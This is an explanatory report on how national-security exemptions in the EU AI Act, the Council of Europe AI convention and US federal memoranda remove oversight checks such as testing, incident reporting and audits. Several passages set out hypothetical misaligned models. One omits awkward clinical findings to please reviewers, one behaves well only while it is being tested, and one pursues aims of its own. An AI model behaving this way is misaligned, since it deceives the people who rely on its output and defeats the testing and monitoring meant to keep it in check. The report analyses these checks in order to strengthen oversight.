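# National-security exemptions in AI regulation and the oversight they remove

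## What is a national-security exemption, and which checks does it remove?

A national-security exemption is a provision that places military, defence, intelligence or national-security activity outside a rule that would otherwise apply. Lawmakers have long included such exemptions in privacy and environmental law, and they now include them in rules for artificial intelligence (AI). The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has one, as does the memorandum that governs how US federal agencies use AI.

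Two announcements about GPT-5.2 in January 2026 illustrate the line between civilian and national-security use. On 8 January, OpenAI (2026) announced a set of products for hospitals that run on its GPT-5.2 models, and named Boston Children's Hospital and Cedars-Sinai among the early customers. Hospital staff could use them to draft discharge summaries or to weigh medical evidence against a patient's record. A week later, Microsoft opened GPT-5.2 to customers of its Secret and Top Secret clouds, which hold the US government's classified work and have no connection to the public internet (*Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government Secret and Top Secret*, 2026). When DefenseScoop reported on an earlier OpenAI model in the Top Secret cloud, it named the intelligence community and the Defense Department as the main agencies that could use it.

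Which AI rules apply depends on who is using the model and for what. Neither the EU AI Act nor the US federal memorandum on AI use covers the work of Boston Children's, a private American hospital. The memorandum does cover hospitals run by the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), because the VA is a federal agency. The VA holds licences for OpenAI's ChatGPT, according to FedScoop's *VA seeks information on new AI interface and API for workforce*. If its doctors relied on GPT-5.2 to diagnose patients, the department would have to test the tool and assess its effects beforehand. Those duties come from the memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies. They would not apply if an intelligence analyst ran the same model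 inside a classified system. Similarly, under *Recital 24*, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, a system sold for civilian purposes falls outside the Act when someone uses it for national security, but civilian use of the same system stays covered.

Microsoft called GPT-5.2 a "frontier" model. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of developing them. The term has no fixed threshold, so a model that counts as frontier in January may no longer count by autumn.

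A misaligned AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, which is different from making mistakes. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) cites a study of AI-written clinical notes that found a hallucination rate (false statements presented as fact) of 1.5 percent. The researchers rated 44 percent of those hallucinations as major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. A model that makes such errors is unreliable. It would be misaligned if, for example, it had learned in training that reviewers reward tidy notes and now left out awkward findings to win approval. A doctor who notices an omission can't tell from the note alone whether unreliability or misalignment caused it.

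### Exclusion, waiver and emergency suspension

A rule can stop applying to security work in several ways, and they differ in how much of a trail they leave.

An exclusion is an exemption written into a rule's scope, so it applies without any decision, date or review. The OMB's exclusion exempts AI that is part of a national security system, which is the US statutory category for information systems used in intelligence, cryptology, command of forces, weapons or classified work.

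A waiver is a decision by a named official to lift a rule that does apply, usually with a reason and sometimes with a time limit. The same memorandum allows waivers under fairly strict conditions. An agency's Chief AI Officer may waive a safety practice for a particular system only after finding in writing that compliance would raise the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate the decision, must report it to the OMB within 30 days with the supporting evidence, and must certify every year that the waiver is still valid. The agency then publishes a summary, as far as the law allows. An agency with no waivers must disclose that too. The VA's inspector general, for example, reported on the web page *Artificial Intelligence Reporting* that the office had none as of November 2025.

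An emergency suspension lifts a rule for as long as a declared crisis requires. The legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou points out in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that the European Convention on Human Rights does not exclude national security from its scope. Article 15 of the Convention lets a government suspend some of its duties, but only during a war or another public emergency threatening the life of the nation. The government may take only the measures that the crisis strictly requires, and it must inform the Secretary General of the Council of Europe.

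The EU's Court of Justice has set comparable conditions for governments that want telecoms companies to retain everyone's data on security grounds. According to Prabu and Wisniak's *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* (2026), a judge must authorise the retention in advance, it must have a time limit, and the threat must be genuine and either present or foreseeable.

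The table compares the OMB's exclusion and waiver with suspension under the Convention.

| | Exclusion | Waiver | Emergency suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The drafters of the rule, once | The agency's Chief AI Officer, case by case | The government, by invoking Article 15 |
| What triggers it | The system's purpose or user | A written finding that compliance would raise risk or block critical operations | War or a public emergency threatening the life of the nation |
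| How long it lasts | No end date | Until revoked, with yearly certification | As long as the crisis strictly requires |
| Who is told | Nobody has to be | The OMB within 30 days, and the public in summary | The Secretary General of the Council of Europe |
| Who can review it | Nobody under the rule itself; a court, if someone can bring a case | The Chief AI Officer and the OMB | National courts and the European Court of Human Rights |

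The exclusion column makes the exemption look a little clearer than it is. Somebody still has to judge whether a given system counts as national security, and it will often be the agency that wants to use the system. Courts can overrule that judgement, but slowly. Prabu and Wisniak describe a Spanish case over BOSCO, an algorithm that decides who gets help with electricity bills. Civio, a civil society group, asked for the source code in 2018, the government refused on national-security grounds, and the Supreme Court ordered access in 2025. That dispute was about secrecy, not the AI Act, and it concerned a publicly known welfare scheme, whereas nobody can bring such a case over a system they have never heard of.

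### The checks at stake

The usual checks in AI rules are risk assessment, testing before release, incident reporting, publication of safety plans, outside audits and penalties. Few rules include all six. Regulators designed most of these checks for ordinary failures, such as errors, bias and leaks of private data, and some are much more useful than others against a misaligned model.

Risk assessment probably reveals the least about a model's aims. The OMB requires agencies to complete a written assessment before they deploy any "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. The assessment covers the system's intended purpose, the quality of its data and its potential effects on the public. This gives later reviewers a baseline for noticing when the system does something other than its stated purpose.

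Testing before release is the most direct check. A good test could catch a model that deceives its users, works around its restrictions or behaves differently when it has reason to think nobody is watching. Agencies often have no access to the model itself. The OMB then lets them test it by querying the service and observing the answers, or by giving the vendor test data and obtaining the results. A misaligned model that recognised the test could behave well until it was over. Testers who can examine the model's internal workings are more likely to notice this, but could still miss it.

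Incident reporting catches problems that tests missed. Pooling reports from many sites helps because a strange output that looks like a glitch at one site suggests a problem with the model if it recurs at forty. But reporting can easily fail, as it did at the VA, whose hospitals use a patient-safety reporting system that receives about 180,000 reports a year. The VA Office of Inspector General searched the system for any mention of AI and found none, although staff were using chat tools to draft clinical notes. The system had no category for AI, and the department had no way to identify notes that AI had helped write.

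An exemption from reporting also harms people outside the exempt area. If an intelligence agency found GPT-5.2 pursuing an aim of its own, hospitals running the same model would want to know, but the OMB's memorandum does not require the agency to tell them.

A published safety plan tells outsiders which dangers a developer tests for and what results would make it hold back a release. Outsiders can then check whether the developer keeps its promises, such as running a promised test before it ships a model, though the plan can't show them that a particular model is misaligned. Federal agencies make similar but weaker disclosures. They must publish plans for complying with the memorandum every two years until 2036, and most must also publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, but the Defense Department and the intelligence community are exempt from the inventory.

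Outside auditors matter because insiders can stop noticing problems they are used to. VA leaders thought of the department's two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, as something like search engines, so they did not class them as high-impact. They did apply that label, and its safeguards, to Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to medical visits and drafts the notes. Inspectors looked at 135 prompts that staff had shared for use in the chat tools and judged 79 to be clinical. Of those, 56 were for writing notes, which is much the same job as the scribe's. If a model were misaligned, an auditor with no stake in its release could ask for the test results that the developer had explained away.

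In this case, the VA lost its safeguards through a decision about classification, without any exclusion or waiver, even though it is a civilian agency that the rules fully cover. The department's target date for new guidance is April 2027. Anyone measuring what an exemption removes should compare it with checks as they work in practice, which fall some way short of what is on paper.

Penalties work by changing what people do with the results of the other checks. A company that faces a fine for hiding a bad test result has a reason to disclose it, but it may also have a reason not to run the test unless the law requires it. OMB relies on a different sanction for agencies, which must stop using a high-impact system that does not meet the minimum practices.

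### A suspension, or a different rulebook?

Critics argue that the exclusion works like an emergency suspension of oversight, but without the safeguards. In their view, the checks stop as they would in a crisis, but no government has to declare an emergency, and the exclusion is permanent, so nothing brings the checks back.

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil liberties group, made a version of this complaint before the EU finished its AI Act. In EDRi's *Potential loopholes in the AI Act could allow use of intrusive tech* (2023), it warned of a "huge regulatory gap" that could let governments revive systems the Act would otherwise ban. After the law's adoption, Prabu and Wisniak, who work for the same group, wrote that the exclusion in the Act's *Article 2* effectively gives governments "a free pass". Their argument concerns surveillance and civil rights. Extending it to misaligned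 AI requires showing that the missing checks would have caught a misaligned model and that nothing of similar strength has replaced them.

Defenders of the exemptions dispute that last point, arguing that an exclusion leaves AI systems subject to different rules, written by people who know the work. The Office of Management and Budget argued in a footnote that the risks of AI in national security systems need proper management, but that these systems are "governed through other policy", such as the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons and the intelligence community's principles of AI ethics. EU legislators argued similarly in Recital 24, calling public international law "the more appropriate legal framework" for military AI and pointing to national rules for national security. Vogiatzoglou, a critic of the EU exclusion, adds that data-protection and human-rights law still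 bind many of the systems it covers.

There is evidence that security agencies run their own checks. Microsoft (2025) announced that its OpenAI service had obtained authorisation for the Top Secret cloud under Intelligence Community Directive 503, which governs the security of the intelligence agencies' information systems. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reports that NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 2026, orders testing and evaluation of AI across the national security enterprise. The stated purposes of that testing are confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability. Tests of integrity or reliability might catch a model with the wrong aims, but such a model might also pass all the tests.

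Outsiders have trouble settling the dispute because many of the rules governing defence and national security are secret. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey of AI rules, found similar exemptions across its sample and excluded defence and national security from its own scope. It explains that these fields come under a separate legal regime, often through unpublished instruments "whose absence from the public record cannot be distinguished from non-existence". Each side can cite part of this explanation. Settling the dispute would require knowing whether the security agencies' own rules contain a counterpart to each of the checks above, who enforces it, and whether a warning about a model ever reaches the people who use it outside the agencies.

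## What do European AI rules exclude?

The EU AI Act bans a short list of practices, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" uses such as policing and credit assessment, and places separate duties on companies that develop general-purpose models. Article 2(3) exempts military, defence and national-security work from most, and perhaps all, of these rules.

The provision's current text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, has three paragraphs. Under the first, the Act does not apply to areas outside the scope of EU law or affect the member states' powers over national security. The second excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as companies sell them, or anyone uses them, "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The third excludes systems that are not sold or put into service in the EU but whose output is used there exclusively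 for those purposes. A French intelligence service could therefore receive analysis from a system running in Virginia without the Act applying to that system.

The word "exclusively" limits the Act's exclusion most. A company that sells one translation system to both an army and a tax office can't claim the exclusion for the whole product. But the phrase "where and in so far" ties the exclusion to each use, so the Act covers the tax office's use of the system but not the army's.

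The phrase "with or without modification" extends the exemption to commercial software that an intelligence agency buys and runs unchanged. Without it, a regulator could argue that an unmodified civilian product remains civilian whoever uses it.

The phrase "regardless of the type of entity" extends the exclusion to private contractors, so a company that runs image-recognition software for an army is treated the same as the army. The phrase is probably the most contested in the provision, because the EU's Court of Justice had earlier treated the involvement of private firms as a reason to apply EU law.

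The Act does not define national security. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, point out that people use the term for secret services, military intelligence and even police intelligence units. A government that interprets the term broadly can therefore claim a broad exclusion, at least until someone challenges it.

### Systems that cross the line

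Under Recital 24 of the EU AI Act, a company that markets a system for both an excluded purpose and an ordinary one must make the system comply with the Act. A recital guides the interpretation of a law but is not itself binding.

If a system developed for military use is later used for civilian, humanitarian or police work, the Act applies, even if the new use is temporary. A relief agency that borrowed an army's drone-imaging software for a week after a flood would come under the Act for that week. Under the recital, whoever uses the system for the new purpose is responsible for ensuring that it complies, unless it already does.

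A civilian body that borrows a military AI system may find it hard to comply with the rules for high-risk uses, because compliance depends on how the developer collected its data and tested the system, and the borrower may have no access to those records. In *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026), Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital-rights network EDRi said that a check when the system enters civilian use comes too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developer trained the model or what assumptions went into it. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX added that military developers may have trained their systems on classified data, or on data collected without consent.

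Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify disagreed that military AI has no governance before that point. He said defence systems already have to meet procurement, certification and operational standards that are "de facto mandatory". This is a fair reply to the claim that nobody checks these systems, but the checks don't help a civilian regulator much unless the military buyer shares the results.

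Applying the Act to a military system that moves into civilian use also depends on someone noticing the move. According to Besliu, no EU institution has the authority to track AI from projects of the European Defence Fund, which pays for military research, after those projects end. One of them, EU-GUARDIAN, received €13.5 million to automate the handling of cyber incidents on military networks. The Spanish company Indra leads the project and also develops IndraMind, a product for both defence operations and civil infrastructure. Under recital 24, the Act would cover IndraMind if it were sold for both uses. An unannounced transfer of tools or data from the military project to a civilian one would be much harder to detect.

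### Does the exclusion reach general-purpose models?

A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks, and developers can build it into many different products. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) explains that a model becomes an AI system under the Act only when somebody combines it with other components, such as a user interface. The Act regulates both models and systems, and the duties on model developers have applied since 2 August 2025, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*. Developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. If a model could pose "systemic risk", they must also evaluate it and report serious incidents. These duties are the Act's most relevant checks on a misaligned frontier model, so it matters whether Article 2(3) removes them.

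The best argument that the AI Act's exclusion for military, defence and national-security purposes doesn't cover AI models is its wording. It covers only "AI systems", whereas Article 2(6) covers "AI systems or AI models" developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and Article 2(8) uses the same pair of terms. Legislators therefore presumably left "models" out of the security exclusion deliberately. The Court of Justice also reads security exceptions to EU law strictly. And developers have duties for their models because of what those models might do across the whole market, which doesn't change when one of the customers is an army.

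There are also decent arguments that the national-security exemption covers the AI Act's rules on AI models. The opening paragraph of Article 2(3) protects states' national-security powers from "this Regulation" as a whole, which includes those rules. A state that trained a model for its own intelligence service could say that EU duties on the model interfere with those powers. It would also be strange to exempt a weapons system but require the developer of the model inside it to answer questions from EU regulators.

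The definitions also limit which duties apply to the state. The duties on models begin when a developer places a model on the market, which means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. A ministry that trains a model and keeps it never does this. "Putting into service" can include a developer's own use, but the term is defined only for systems. However, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, recital 97 treats a developer as having placed its model on the market if it builds the model into its own system and then sells that system or puts it into service. It is unclear whether this still holds when Article 2(3) excludes the system.

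The dispute hardly matters for models on general sale. A developer that sells a model to European businesses must meet the model duties whatever a defence ministry does with its copy. A model that a state trains and keeps for itself is probably outside the Act, because nobody has put it on the market. The case is harder when a company trains a model under contract and sells it only to one ministry. The literal text favours applying the model duties, because the company is supplying a model commercially, but the ministry would have a reasonable argument from the opening paragraph.

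Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development done before a system or model goes on the market or into service. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, meaning outside a laboratory or simulation. The definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research or prototyping before their release, an overlap that *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) presents as somewhat puzzling. A laboratory's experiments on an unreleased model therefore fall largely outside the Act, whoever the eventual customer is.

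This pre-release exclusion ends for a civilian product when the developer starts selling it. If only an intelligence agency will ever use a system, Article 2(3) continues to exclude it after release, so the system could go from first experiment to retirement without the Act's system rules ever applying.

### How the exclusion grew

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 excluded only AI systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. National governments, which negotiate EU laws through the Council, wanted to exclude national security as well. Vogiatzoglou recounts in Verfassungsblog that member states tried in 2021 to put a broad national-security exception, covering both public and private actors, into a proposed regulation on the privacy of electronic communications. The fate of that regulation was still uncertain when she wrote, but almost the same words ended up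 in the AI Act in the last stage of negotiations.

The argument that public international law suits military AI better dates from a compromise text by Slovenia, which held the Council's rotating presidency in the second half of 2021. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) quotes the passage, and recital 24 repeats it almost word for word. The recital gives separate reasons for excluding national security, which are that member states have sole responsibility for it and that national-security work has its own operational needs.

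*First Analysis of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) finds that the Act's final text clearly followed the position of the Council, which strengthened the exclusion to protect the EU's strategic autonomy and the member states' powers over internal security. It defends part of the result, arguing that autonomous weapons need international rules, which a regional law can't supply. That is a good reason to exclude weapons, but a much weaker one to exclude systems such as software that an intelligence agency uses to sort visa applications.

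Civil-society groups objected mostly to the national-security part, which ECNL, the European Disability Forum and the Center for Democracy and Technology criticised in 2024. According to Vogiatzoglou, they feared that governments would invoke national security in fields where it doesn't belong, such as border management, and that the lack of a common definition would make this easy.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended Article 2 of the Act in three places but left Article 2(3) unchanged.

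### Could the Court of Justice narrow it?

Governments base the national-security exclusion in Article 2(3) of the AI Act on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. If Article 4(2) placed everything connected with national security outside EU law, the exclusion would only restate the Treaty, and no court could narrow it.

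In two judgments of 6 October 2020, the Court of Justice held that a national-security purpose doesn't by itself make EU law inapplicable, rejecting several governments' argument that their measures fell outside it. *Privacy International* concerned British rules under which the government could order telecoms companies to hand over bulk data about their customers' communications to the security and intelligence agencies. *La Quadrature du Net* concerned French and Belgian rules that made companies retain such data. When a state imposes duties on private firms in a field that EU law governs, those duties have to comply with EU law. Only national-security activities that the state carries out itself, without imposing such duties on private firms, fall outside EU law.

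Constantino and van der Linden conclude from this that the Treaty did not require legislators to exempt national security from the AI Act. Vogiatzoglou goes further, arguing that the phrase "regardless of the type of entity" erases the distinction the Court drew between state and private activity, and that the case law, as part of the EU's primary law, should override the Act.

The first claim is sound, but the second needs an extra step. In 2020 the Court was interpreting a privacy directive that already governed how telecoms companies handled data, and it refused to let member states use the Treaty to avoid that directive. In the AI Act, the EU's legislators wrote the exception themselves. The EU's power to regulate private firms working on national security doesn't oblige it to do so in every law. To strike out the phrase, the Court would have to find that excluding these firms breaches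 a higher rule, perhaps in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

A more likely route is to read "national security" narrowly. *La Quadrature du Net* defines it as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, including against activities such as terrorism that could seriously destabilise a country. The Court distinguished such threats from the general and permanent risk of tensions or serious crime, which belongs to public security. Under this distinction, a system that screens every traveller every day for signs of ordinary crime would be a public-security system, and the Act would cover it.

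However, the test is difficult to apply to AI products. As Vogiatzoglou points out, a developer can't know at the time of sale whether its system will face acute or routine threats. Terrorism and cyberattacks also fall under both headings.

The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on banned practices also call for a narrow interpretation of the military, national-security and research exclusions, so that they don't undermine the Act's protective aims (as summarised in eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*). The guidelines don't bind the courts. Until a case reaches the Court of Justice, the Commission and national authorities have to enforce the limits of the exclusions, and Vogiatzoglou expects their approaches to differ from country to country.

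The strongest test case would probably resemble the telecoms cases, with a government ordering an AI company to run its commercial model for an intelligence agency. The company would be a private firm in a market that EU law already governs, acting under a duty imposed by the state. If personal data came from private firms, EU data-protection law would apply to it however the Court interpreted the AI Act. That would protect the people the data describes, but it wouldn't require anyone to test whether the model deceives its operators.

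### A ministry, a police force and a bank

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model and uses it to build a system that reads people's records and gives each person a risk score. It sells the system to a defence ministry in November 2026 for vetting people near its bases, to a police force in June 2027 for assessing suspects, and to a bank in January 2028 for deciding who gets a loan. The table shows when the Act's duties would begin.

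| Sale | Is the use excluded? | Duties that begin |
|---|---|---|
| Defence ministry, November 2026 | Yes, while the use stays exclusively for defence | None for the system. The duties on the model are open to argument. |
| Police force, June 2027 | No | The bans and the model developer's duties apply at once. The high-risk duties apply by 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly on or after 2 December 2027. |
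| Bank, January 2028 | No | The bans apply at once. The high-risk duties also apply at once, unless the company can rely on the earlier police sale. |

The AI Act would not restrict the ministry's use of the system, even for practices that the Act bans elsewhere, but other laws still would.

The sale to the police immediately brings the system under the Act's bans, most of which have applied since February 2025. Two new bans, on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material, apply from 2 December 2026. One of the older bans forbids predicting from profiling alone that a person will commit a crime, which this system might well do. The fine for breaking a ban can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, according to eucrim. Under recital 97, the company also takes on the duties of a model developer, because it is now marketing its own model inside its own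 system for a use the Act does not exclude.

The high-risk duties take effect later. They include risk management, data governance, human oversight and a conformity assessment, in which a developer shows that a system meets the requirements. For police and credit systems, the Omnibus moved the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For systems already on the market by then, the duties apply only after a significant change in design, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The police could therefore use an unchanged system for more than three years before the high-risk duties applied to it. Even then, the Act makes several exceptions for law enforcement.

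The bank buys its copy after the high-risk duties start in December 2027, but the company could argue that the grace period still covers it. Under the European Union's recital, the grace period depends on when the first unit of a given "type and model" was sold, and later units also benefit if the design stays the same. The company could therefore point to its sale to the police in June 2027. If that argument worked, the bank's copy would have no final deadline, because the 2030 deadline applies only to systems meant for public authorities. A regulator would answer that a credit-scoring product is different from a policing product, even if both use the same code, and that seems the better reading.

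A company that hadn't sold to the police probably couldn't base the same argument on its sale to the ministry. The Act didn't apply to that sale, so it would be odd to count it as placing a high-risk system on the market under the Act. The recital doesn't cover this case.

A company that expected to sell to all three customers would have good reason to build to the civilian standard from the start. Vogiatzoglou doubts that developing a separate, non-compliant version for security agencies would be profitable, and suggests that the exclusion may be more of a power play than something companies use. That seems plausible for firms with large civilian markets, but it is less reassuring about contractors that sell only to defence ministries, or about agencies that build their own systems.

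### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law in May 2024. Article 3 excludes national defence entirely. States are not required to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still comply with international law, including human-rights law, and respect democratic institutions. The article also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights or democracy.

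The national-security exemption in the Council of Europe's AI convention became broader during the negotiations. The December 2023 draft, which Constantino and van der Linden discuss, covered only "essential" national-security interests, but the final text dropped that word. It kept the condition that exempted activities comply with international law. The operative text of Article 2(3) of the AI Act has no such condition, though the condition mostly restates obligations that states already have.

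The convention is not yet binding. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, to enter into force, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States and the United Kingdom, and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from member countries.

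The EU declared at ratification that it would apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act. A defence contractor whose system is exempt under Article 2(3) of the Act would therefore gain no new duties from that declaration, even after the convention enters into force.

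## What do US AI rules exclude?

The US federal government controls its own use of AI mainly through White House memoranda. Two April 2025 memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set the rules for ordinary government work. A third, which President Trump signed in June 2026, covers the security agencies. Which memoranda apply depends on a definition Congress wrote for a computer security law.

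### The test for a national security system

The definition is in section 3552 of the U.S. Code's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents*. It covers only information systems that a federal agency uses or operates, or that a contractor or other organisation uses or operates on an agency's behalf. Such a system is a national security system if it meets any one of these conditions:

- It involves intelligence activities.
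- It involves cryptologic activities related to national security, such as code-breaking.
- It involves command and control of military forces.
- It involves equipment that is an integral part of a weapon or weapons system.
- It is critical to the direct fulfilment of military or intelligence missions.
- Procedures for classified information protect it at all times.

The statute makes an exception for "routine administrative and business applications", such as payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management, but the exception limits only the condition about direct fulfilment of missions. A payroll system that always runs under classified procedures is still a national security system.

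Some conditions are much easier to meet than others. One requires a system to be "critical" to a mission, but others require only that it "involve" intelligence, cryptology, command or weapons, and the definition doesn't specify how much involvement is enough.

An Army chatbot that answers soldiers' questions about their pay would be an ordinary government system if it ran on an unclassified network. Someone could argue that it is critical to military missions, since an army can't function for long without paying its soldiers, but the payroll exception would still apply. The same chatbot could be treated differently at an intelligence agency, where even the staff list may be secret. If it always ran under procedures for classified information, the payroll exception wouldn't make it an ordinary system.

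A system that uses a model to summarise intercepted messages for intelligence analysts is clearly a national security system, because it involves intelligence activities whether or not the network is classified. That label applies to the system rather than the model, so it wouldn't apply just because a Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospital used the same model.

A cyber agent, meaning an AI system that finds weaknesses in computer networks and acts on them with little human direction, is harder to classify. If a military unit used one to attack an enemy's air defences, the agent would be critical to a military mission and perhaps part of a weapons system. If the VA used one to find and patch holes in its hospital networks, it would probably meet none of the conditions. If a developer tested even a very dangerous agent in its own laboratory, with no agency involved, the definition wouldn't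 apply.

Civilian agencies also run some national security systems and evidently have trouble identifying them. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12*, a cybersecurity order that followed in June 2026, set up a working group to do this. NSPM-12 also uses a wider definition, which adds certain defence and intelligence systems from section 3553 of the same title. OMB's memoranda cite only section 3552, so the wider definition doesn't expand their exclusions.

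### What OMB requires, and of whom

The Department of Veterans Affairs must follow M-25-21, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memorandum on using AI, which replaced the Biden administration's M-24-10. M-25-21's strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI. OMB lists 15 kinds of use it presumes are high-impact, from diagnosing patients to deciding who gets a government loan. An official who thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer.

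The exclusion for national security systems removes many uses that would otherwise count as high-impact AI. Several entries on the high-impact list sound military, including attacks or active defence that could seriously injure people, work with hazardous biological agents, and the movement of robots and aircraft. The definition of high-impact AI also covers decisions about "strategic assets or resources", including classified information. Because of the exclusion, the duties apply to a civilian laboratory's work on pathogens but not to a weapon.

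Agencies had until April 2026 to document seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. Two of them, testing and a written impact assessment, come before deployment. A reviewer from inside the agency who took no part in developing the system must examine the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. The other five practices are:

- monitoring the system after deployment
- training the people who operate it
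- human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable
- a way for affected people to get a human review and appeal
- a way for users and the public to give feedback

Monitoring is probably the most useful of these against a misaligned model, because a model that behaved well in testing might behave badly afterwards. OMB requires monitoring that can detect "unforeseen circumstances" and changes to a system after deployment. A small, short pilot is exempt from the minimum practices if the Chief AI Officer certifies it, but the agency must still apply them where practicable.

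M-25-21 has several exclusions for security work, but only one depends on the definition of a national security system. That one covers AI "being used as a component" of such a system. Separately, the intelligence agencies don't have to follow the minimum practices for any of their systems, though OMB encourages them to. An intelligence agency's unclassified recruitment tool is therefore exempt even if it isn't a national security system. The Defense Department is exempt from the inventory but must follow the practices for its ordinary systems.

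Another exclusion is in a footnote about the word "agency". Under the statute that OMB cites, the word doesn't include government-owned facilities that contractors operate, such as the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos and other laboratories engaged in national defence research. The memorandum may still cover AI that such a laboratory develops on behalf of the Energy Department, but the laboratory doesn't have to appoint a Chief AI Officer or publish its own inventory.

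OMB director Russell Vought set the rules for buying AI in a companion memorandum, M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). Before choosing a vendor, an agency must identify a system's foreseeable uses and decide, as far as it can, whether any are likely to be high-impact. Its contracts must permanently bar vendors from training commercial AI on the agency's non-public data without the agency's consent. Where practicable, the agency should also see the product tested in conditions similar to those where it will be used.

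The intelligence agencies are exempt from all of M-25-22. For other agencies, Vought excluded AI "acquired for use as a component" of a national security system. This exclusion depends on why an agency bought the AI, whereas the one in M-25-21 depends on how the agency is using it now. If the Army bought a model to help select targets and later gave a copy to its personnel office to help decide promotions, M-25-21 would apply to the promotions. But the Army would not have had to follow M-25-22 when it bought the model, so the contract might not give the personnel office what it needed to test and monitor it. European civilian bodies that borrow military systems face a similar problem under the EU AI Act.

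### From NSM-25 to NSPM-11

President Biden signed NSM-25, a national security memorandum on AI, in October 2024. Its definition of a national security system, which Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) sets out, was nearly the same as the next administration's. The change of administration therefore altered the rules much more than the range of systems they covered.

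NSM-25 came with a separate framework that contained most of its concrete safeguards. According to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the framework banned certain uses, identified high-impact uses that needed more scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk. It banned, for example, removing humans from the process by which a president decides to use nuclear weapons.

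The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" on 5 June 2026. It organises its own policy under four headings, which it calls pillars:

- **Adoption.** Security agencies must remove unnecessary barriers to deployment and make the most advanced frontier models widely available to their staff "without delay".
- **Adaptation.** They should use commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and customise it or build their own where security or the mission requires.
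- **Assurance.** All the AI they adopt must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and they must test it.
- **Accountability.** Commanders and agency heads are responsible for keeping AI use within the law and the Constitution.

The table compares the safeguards in the two memoranda.

| | NSM-25 and its framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | A list of specific bans | Censoring free speech, embedding ideological bias, and unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
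| High-impact uses | Extra scrutiny | No such category |
| Minimum practices | Set out in the framework | General requirements for all AI, with a governance policy to follow |
| Waivers | Agencies could waive minimum practices | Agencies can delay ending a company's contract |
| Inventories | Agencies had to list high-impact uses | None |
| Testing of frontier models | Voluntary, through a civilian standards body | By the security agencies |

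NSPM-11's prohibitions are weaker than they look in the table. Its ban on unlawful surveillance adds little to existing law. NSPM-12 only partly fills the gap on inventories. It requires every agency to update a list of its national security systems each year. The White House requires the list to include the number of these systems, but not to identify which of them contain AI.

NSPM-11's assurance pillar comes closer to addressing misaligned AI than anything in OMB's list of minimum practices. It requires steerability, defined as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour "to pursue a given set of objectives". A model that pursued its own aims would fail that requirement, even if it never made a factual error. Controllability means being able to monitor and correct a system. NSPM-11 also directs agencies to prioritise research on both.

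NSPM-11 is much less specific about how anyone would find out that a model was not steerable. The White House ordered the Defense Department, through the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard testing methods within 120 days, by 3 October 2026. Two White House officials then review the methods, which the agencies will publish only "where appropriate". NSPM-11 also defines "AI incident response" to cover technical malfunctions as well as attacks, but none of its orders uses the term, so it contains no duty to report a malfunctioning model to anyone.

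### The governance policy and the classified annex

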